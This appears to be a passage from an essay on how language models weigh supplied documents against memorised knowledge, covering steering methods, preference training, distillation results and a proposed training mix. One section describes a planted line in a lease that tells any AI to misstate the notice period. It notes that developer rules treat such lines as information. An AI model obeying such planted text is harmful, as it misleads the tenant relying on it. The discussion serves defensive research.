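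Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, built a dial that can turn a model towards either source. Their program, CK-PLUG, also compares predictions with and without the document, but intervenes only at tokens where the document makes the model less certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. At those tokens, it ranks the leading candidates by

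$$\alpha \log p_{\text{none}} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{p_{\text{doc}}}{p_{\text{none}}}$$

where $p_{\text{none}}$ and $p_{\text{doc}}$ are a token's probabilities without and with the document. When $\alpha$ is 1, only memory counts. When it is 0, only the change that the document caused counts. At 0.5 the two $p_{\text{none}}$ terms cancel, so the ranking is the same as in ordinary decoding.

On questions with false passages, the dial moved Llama3-8B's memorization ratio from 9.9 percent at one end to 71.9 percent at the other. The paper's abstract gives 42.1 percent as the baseline, but its results list 43.5 percent for the unmodified model and 42.1 percent for the dial's midpoint. The ratio doesn't show one drawback, because it leaves out answers that match neither the document nor the model's memory. With the dial turned fully towards the text, Llama3-8B gave the document's answer 63.5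 percent of the time and the remembered answer 7.3 percent of the time, so more than a quarter of its answers matched neither.

Someone also has to choose CK-PLUG's setting. Its automatic option favours whichever source leaves the model more certain, and *Parameters vs. Context* reports modest gains from it on most ordinary retrieval tasks. Certainty is a poor guide for leases, since a model may be most certain about the standard clause that the parties changed. CK-PLUG can also fail to protect against a persuasive forgery, because if a false passage makes the model more certain, it detects no conflict and leaves the model's choice unchanged.

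JUICE works inside the network. Li and colleagues designed it to cope with the interference they had found between attention heads. Their method has two stages:

1. **Choose the heads.** The researchers scale each head's output up or down on four sample questions, and keep a few heads whose adjustment helps the desired answer in every type of conflict.
2. **Run the model twice.** The program saves the chosen heads' outputs from an undisturbed first run. In the second run, it adds scaled copies of those outputs at the same heads.

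The first run matters because it records what each head does before upstream adjustments change it. Given a fluent false passage, Gemma-2b gave the true answer 0.2 percent of the time. Telling it to use its memory raised this only to 10.5 percent. JUICE raised it to 73.4 percent, compared with 52.7 percent for a version with a single run. When the researchers used the method to favour the text instead, average accuracy on five other datasets rose from 45.0 to 66.2 percent.

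JUICE requires access to the network's internals, and its tests covered six small open models. Like CK-PLUG's manual dial, it needs someone to choose the direction in advance. A chatbot could choose separately for each question only if it could recognize whether the user wants the document's contents or the truth, and neither method solves this harder problem.

### Rewarding answers that follow the text

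Preference training shows a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely. In *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the preferred response follows a false passage, while the other gives the true answer. One passage describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as an American and names Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, as president of the United States. The model must name the head of state of Moore's country of citizenship, and training favors "Željko Komšić" over "Charles III".

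The method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the model to increase

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\pi$ gives their probabilities under the model in training, and $\pi_0$ gives them under the original model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The expression grows when the preferred response gains proportionally more probability than the rejected one.

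The training made both models follow the passage more often. On questions with one false fact, Qwen2-7B's rate rose from 24.0 to 74.3 percent, and Llama2-7B's rose from 61.5 to 92.3 percent. Qwen2-7B reached only 24.8 percent when it was trained to imitate the preferred responses, with no rejected ones for comparison.

The researchers also used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to check that the models had not become less truthful. Scores changed by at most slightly more than two points. But TruthfulQA supplies no document, so it can't detect false adoption. A model could keep every fact it knew and still repeat false claims from a document it was given. The question about Moore doesn't mention the passage, so this training may well have taught the models to repeat such claims.

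Reinforcement learning can produce similar behaviour without written pairs. The model tries each question several times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes generating four kinds of short question with easily checked answers, then training both short and long responses with three rule-based rewards that need no human labels. The paper reports large improvements on 11 tasks, with some results better than those of GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI models from 2024.

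Researchers continue to build training sets of this kind. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) is a collection of passages with swapped names, meant to train models to follow retrieved text.

Quote-Tuning rewards quotation instead of agreement. In *Verifiable by Design* (2024), researchers sampled several responses to each question, ranked them by how much they quoted word for word from a trusted collection such as Wikipedia, and trained the model to prefer higher-ranked ones. This increased verbatim quotation by up to 130 percent, so if quotations had made up 10 percent of a model's text, they might now make up 23 percent.

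The model recalls these quotations from its training data, so in legal terms they are recitals from memory, though a program can check them against the original. A developer could use the same ranking with a supplied lease and count only quotations that appear in the file. The reward would also have to depend on a correct answer, or the model could get it by padding a wrong answer with accurately quoted but irrelevant clauses.

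### Better answers, weaker reading

Training can make a model more accurate on documents but less responsive to what they contain. Xu, Zhao and colleagues found this in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (November 2026), a study of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". In their version, the student writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's.

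They asked questions about scientific papers. For each paper, they made an edited copy in which one fact and every mention that depended on it had changed, so that the copy supported a different answer. The student was Qwen3-4B:

| Result | Before distillation | After distillation | After distillation with paired documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original paper | 49.0% | 52.4% | 51.9% |
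| Correct on the edited paper | 44.5% | 39.2% | 42.7% |
| Kept the original answer after the edit | 20.1% | 35.8% | 25.9% |
| Declined to answer when the evidence was missing | 22.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |

The third row includes only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original paper. A developer who tested only unaltered papers would see the first row and conclude that distillation had helped. The increase in kept answers was about 20 points where the student had most strongly favoured the original answer before training, and 5 points where it had favoured it least.

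The last column shows a partial remedy. Xu and colleagues trained the student on both versions of each document together and added a penalty when it didn't clearly prefer the right answer for each version. For one document, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\; m - s(\text{supported answer}) + s(\text{other answer})\big)$$

where $s$ is the average log probability of the answer's tokens and $m$ is the required margin, set at 0.2. Suppose that, given a lease requiring sixty days, the model scores "sixty" at −0.4 and "thirty" at −0.5. It prefers the right answer by only 0.1, so the penalty is 0.1. A model that ignores the lease and always prefers "thirty" can satisfy the thirty-day version but not the sixty-day one.

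The paired documents recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy that distillation had lost on edited papers, but the student was still worse on the last three rows than before any distillation. Showing the teacher the exact passage containing the answer worked much better. The student then scored 60.6 percent on original papers and 52.6 percent on edited ones, though people first had to mark the passage in each training document.

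Xu and colleagues warn against treating a model's obedience to altered text as a general measure of trustworthiness, since the supplied evidence may be false. Their method makes a model respond to the supplied text, but developers also need the model to recognize when that text may be wrong.

### Instructions and developers' written rules

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to use the passage. One of the prompts that Bi and colleagues compared with Context-DPO combines this instruction with a device from earlier research, which presents the passage as a person's statement and asks for the answer in that person's opinion. With this wording, the question is about what the passage says rather than what is true. On single-fact questions, the prompt raised Qwen2-7B's use of the passage from 24.0 to 58.0 percent but lowered Llama3-8B's from 35.8 to 32.7 percent.

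AI companies also publish general rules for their models. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec give instructions inside attached files no authority by default. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, its model Claude should similarly treat instructions in a shared document as information, not commands.

These provisions concern whether a model should obey a document. Suppose a landlord hides a line in a lease telling any AI system to give the notice period as thirty days, while the notice clause requires sixty. Under either company's rule, the model should not follow the hidden line. It should report sixty days, and mentioning the hidden line would also help the tenant.

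A developer could add a similar rule about reporting that tells the model to answer questions about a document from the document, answer questions of truth from all the available evidence, and state any disagreement. This suggestion is an inference from the legal distinction, and a model would still need training to follow the rule. The experiments with FutureBench's prompts suggest that an instruction to check a document can backfire if it also gives the document priority.

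### Training examples for each part of the rule

The original document rule suggests dividing training examples by what the user asks and what has happened to the document. This is a proposal with no results yet:

| Case and its legal counterpart | Example | Answer to reward | Answer to penalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents (Rule 1002) | "What notice does this lease require?" The lease reads "sixty" | "Sixty days", with the clause quoted | "Thirty days" |
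| Truth (outside Rule 1002) | "What is the capital of Poland?" A supplied guidebook names Kraków | "Warsaw", with a note that the guidebook differs | "Kraków" |
| Absent file (Rule 1004) | "Summarize the attached lease." No file arrived | A request for the file, or general information labelled as such | Any claim about what this lease contains |
| Doubtful file (Rules 901, 1003 and 1008) | "What notice does this lease require?" Page 4 is missing | "Sixty days, but page 4 is missing and may change this" | A silent correction to "thirty", or "sixty" with no mention of the gap |

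Each row needs ordinary examples beside it, or the model may learn a shortcut. If every training message that mentions an attachment lacks one, the model will learn to report files as missing even when they are present. It will also attach warnings to honestly negotiated terms if every unusual lease in the training set is suspect. The developer should include the same requests with complete, sound files and penalize unfounded doubts.

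The truth row needs the most care. If the supplied page is always wrong, the model can score well by ignoring it, and would then fail on recent news and amended laws. This is a serious risk because Kim and colleagues found that errors in 1 percent of the facts in the training text were enough to shift their models towards memory. Many examples should therefore supply a correct document that updates an outdated memory, such as the current text of Rule 106. Others should cover events missing from the model's training data and reward the model for attributing the claim to its source, as in "The article names her as the winner, but I can't confirm it."

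Reinforcement learning may struggle with rare but correct behaviour. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on games in which a key usually opens a chest but sometimes stops working, and the player must switch to a hammer. The models made a group of attempts at each problem, and a group could teach the switch only if at least one attempt switched and won. A training run had an even chance of learning to switch when about 35 such groups were expected over the whole run. When the switch was too rare, training made it rarer, because it kept rewarding use of the key.

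Suppose a model reports a missing file in 1 of every 200 attempts, and the developer uses groups of eight. The chance that a group contains at least one such report is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^8 \approx 3.9\%$$

so it would take about 890 groups to expect 35 useful ones. The figure of 35 comes from tiny models in a puzzle world and changed with the training method, so this is only an illustration. But it suggests that a developer should first measure how often the model already behaves correctly in each row. If the answer is almost never, written demonstrations are probably a better start than rewards alone.

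### Why agreement with the text is the wrong reward

Suppose a developer gives a model one point whenever its answer matches the supplied page. On the guidebook page that names Kraków, a model that always copies gets a point whether the user asks what the book says or what is true. A model that answers both questions correctly gets a point only when asked what the book says. Training on this reward would therefore push models towards copying and increase false adoption.

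*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) similarly distinguishes complying with a retrieved document from resolving a conflict with it, which requires the model to detect the disagreement and decide what to do. Training that rewards agreement with the document reinforces only compliance.

Making the reward depend on the question removes this incentive, but the size of the new incentive depends on the mix. Let $k$ be the share of examples in which the document contradicts a correct memory, and let $c$ be the share of those that ask about contents. A model that always copies the document loses points only on the remaining conflicts, so compared with a perfect model it loses

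$$k(1-c).$$

If 10 percent of the examples contain conflicts and 90 percent of those ask about contents, a model that copies everything loses only 1 percent of the points. Training would then do little to teach it the distinction. If the conflict examples are split equally between the two kinds of question, the loss rises to 5 percent. The developer can raise it further by adding more conflicts, as long as correct documents still outnumber false ones.

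The safest design asks both questions about the same page, as in the proposed test. Xu and colleagues kept the question fixed and changed the document, which teaches a model to read. This design extends their idea by keeping the document fixed and changing the question, which would teach the model when to rely on what it has read.

### What would show that the mix works

A developer could train three copies of one model for the same length of time, the first on ordinary examples, the second with a reward for agreeing with the text, and the third with the mixed scheme. If the argument above is right, the second copy will have a low override rate but a higher false adoption rate than the first, and the third should have lower rates of both errors than the first. If the second copy's false adoption rate doesn't rise, the main objection to methods like Context-DPO is wrong, or at least much weaker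 than it looks.

The results would also have to rule out easier explanations:

- **The model learned a phrase.** It might treat "according to" as a signal to copy and ignore the meaning of the question. The tester should use wordings that never appeared in training, including questions about contents that don't name the document.
- **The model learned to distrust documents.** False adoption would fall, but so would accuracy on true reports of recent events. The tester has to measure both.
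- **The model learned the subject.** A model trained on guidebooks should also improve on contracts, and the contracts should include real ones with unusual negotiated terms.
- **The model became evasive.** The share of correct answers has to stay up, and warnings about missing or doubtful files have to stay rare when the files are complete and sound.

Detecting a small difference takes many test items. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the override rate from 15 to 10 percent, the tester needs about 680 items for each copy, or somewhat fewer if all the copies answer the same items. The developer should also repeat each training run, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that two runs with identical settings could end with opposite results.

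Existing benchmarks partly test whether models keep to their sources. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, uses FaithEval's questions with missing or inconsistent evidence and connects them to legal work, where case files are often incomplete and search results contradict each other. The paper leaves out FaithEval's counterfactual questions, so its FaithEval score doesn't measure whether a model reports a surprising clause accurately.

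The gain may be small on the best models when the user tells them which source to use, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 already followed such instructions well in Jeripity Venkata's test. Most users give no such instruction, so the most useful comparison would be on questions like "How much notice do I have to give?", where the model has to infer that the answer is in the lease.
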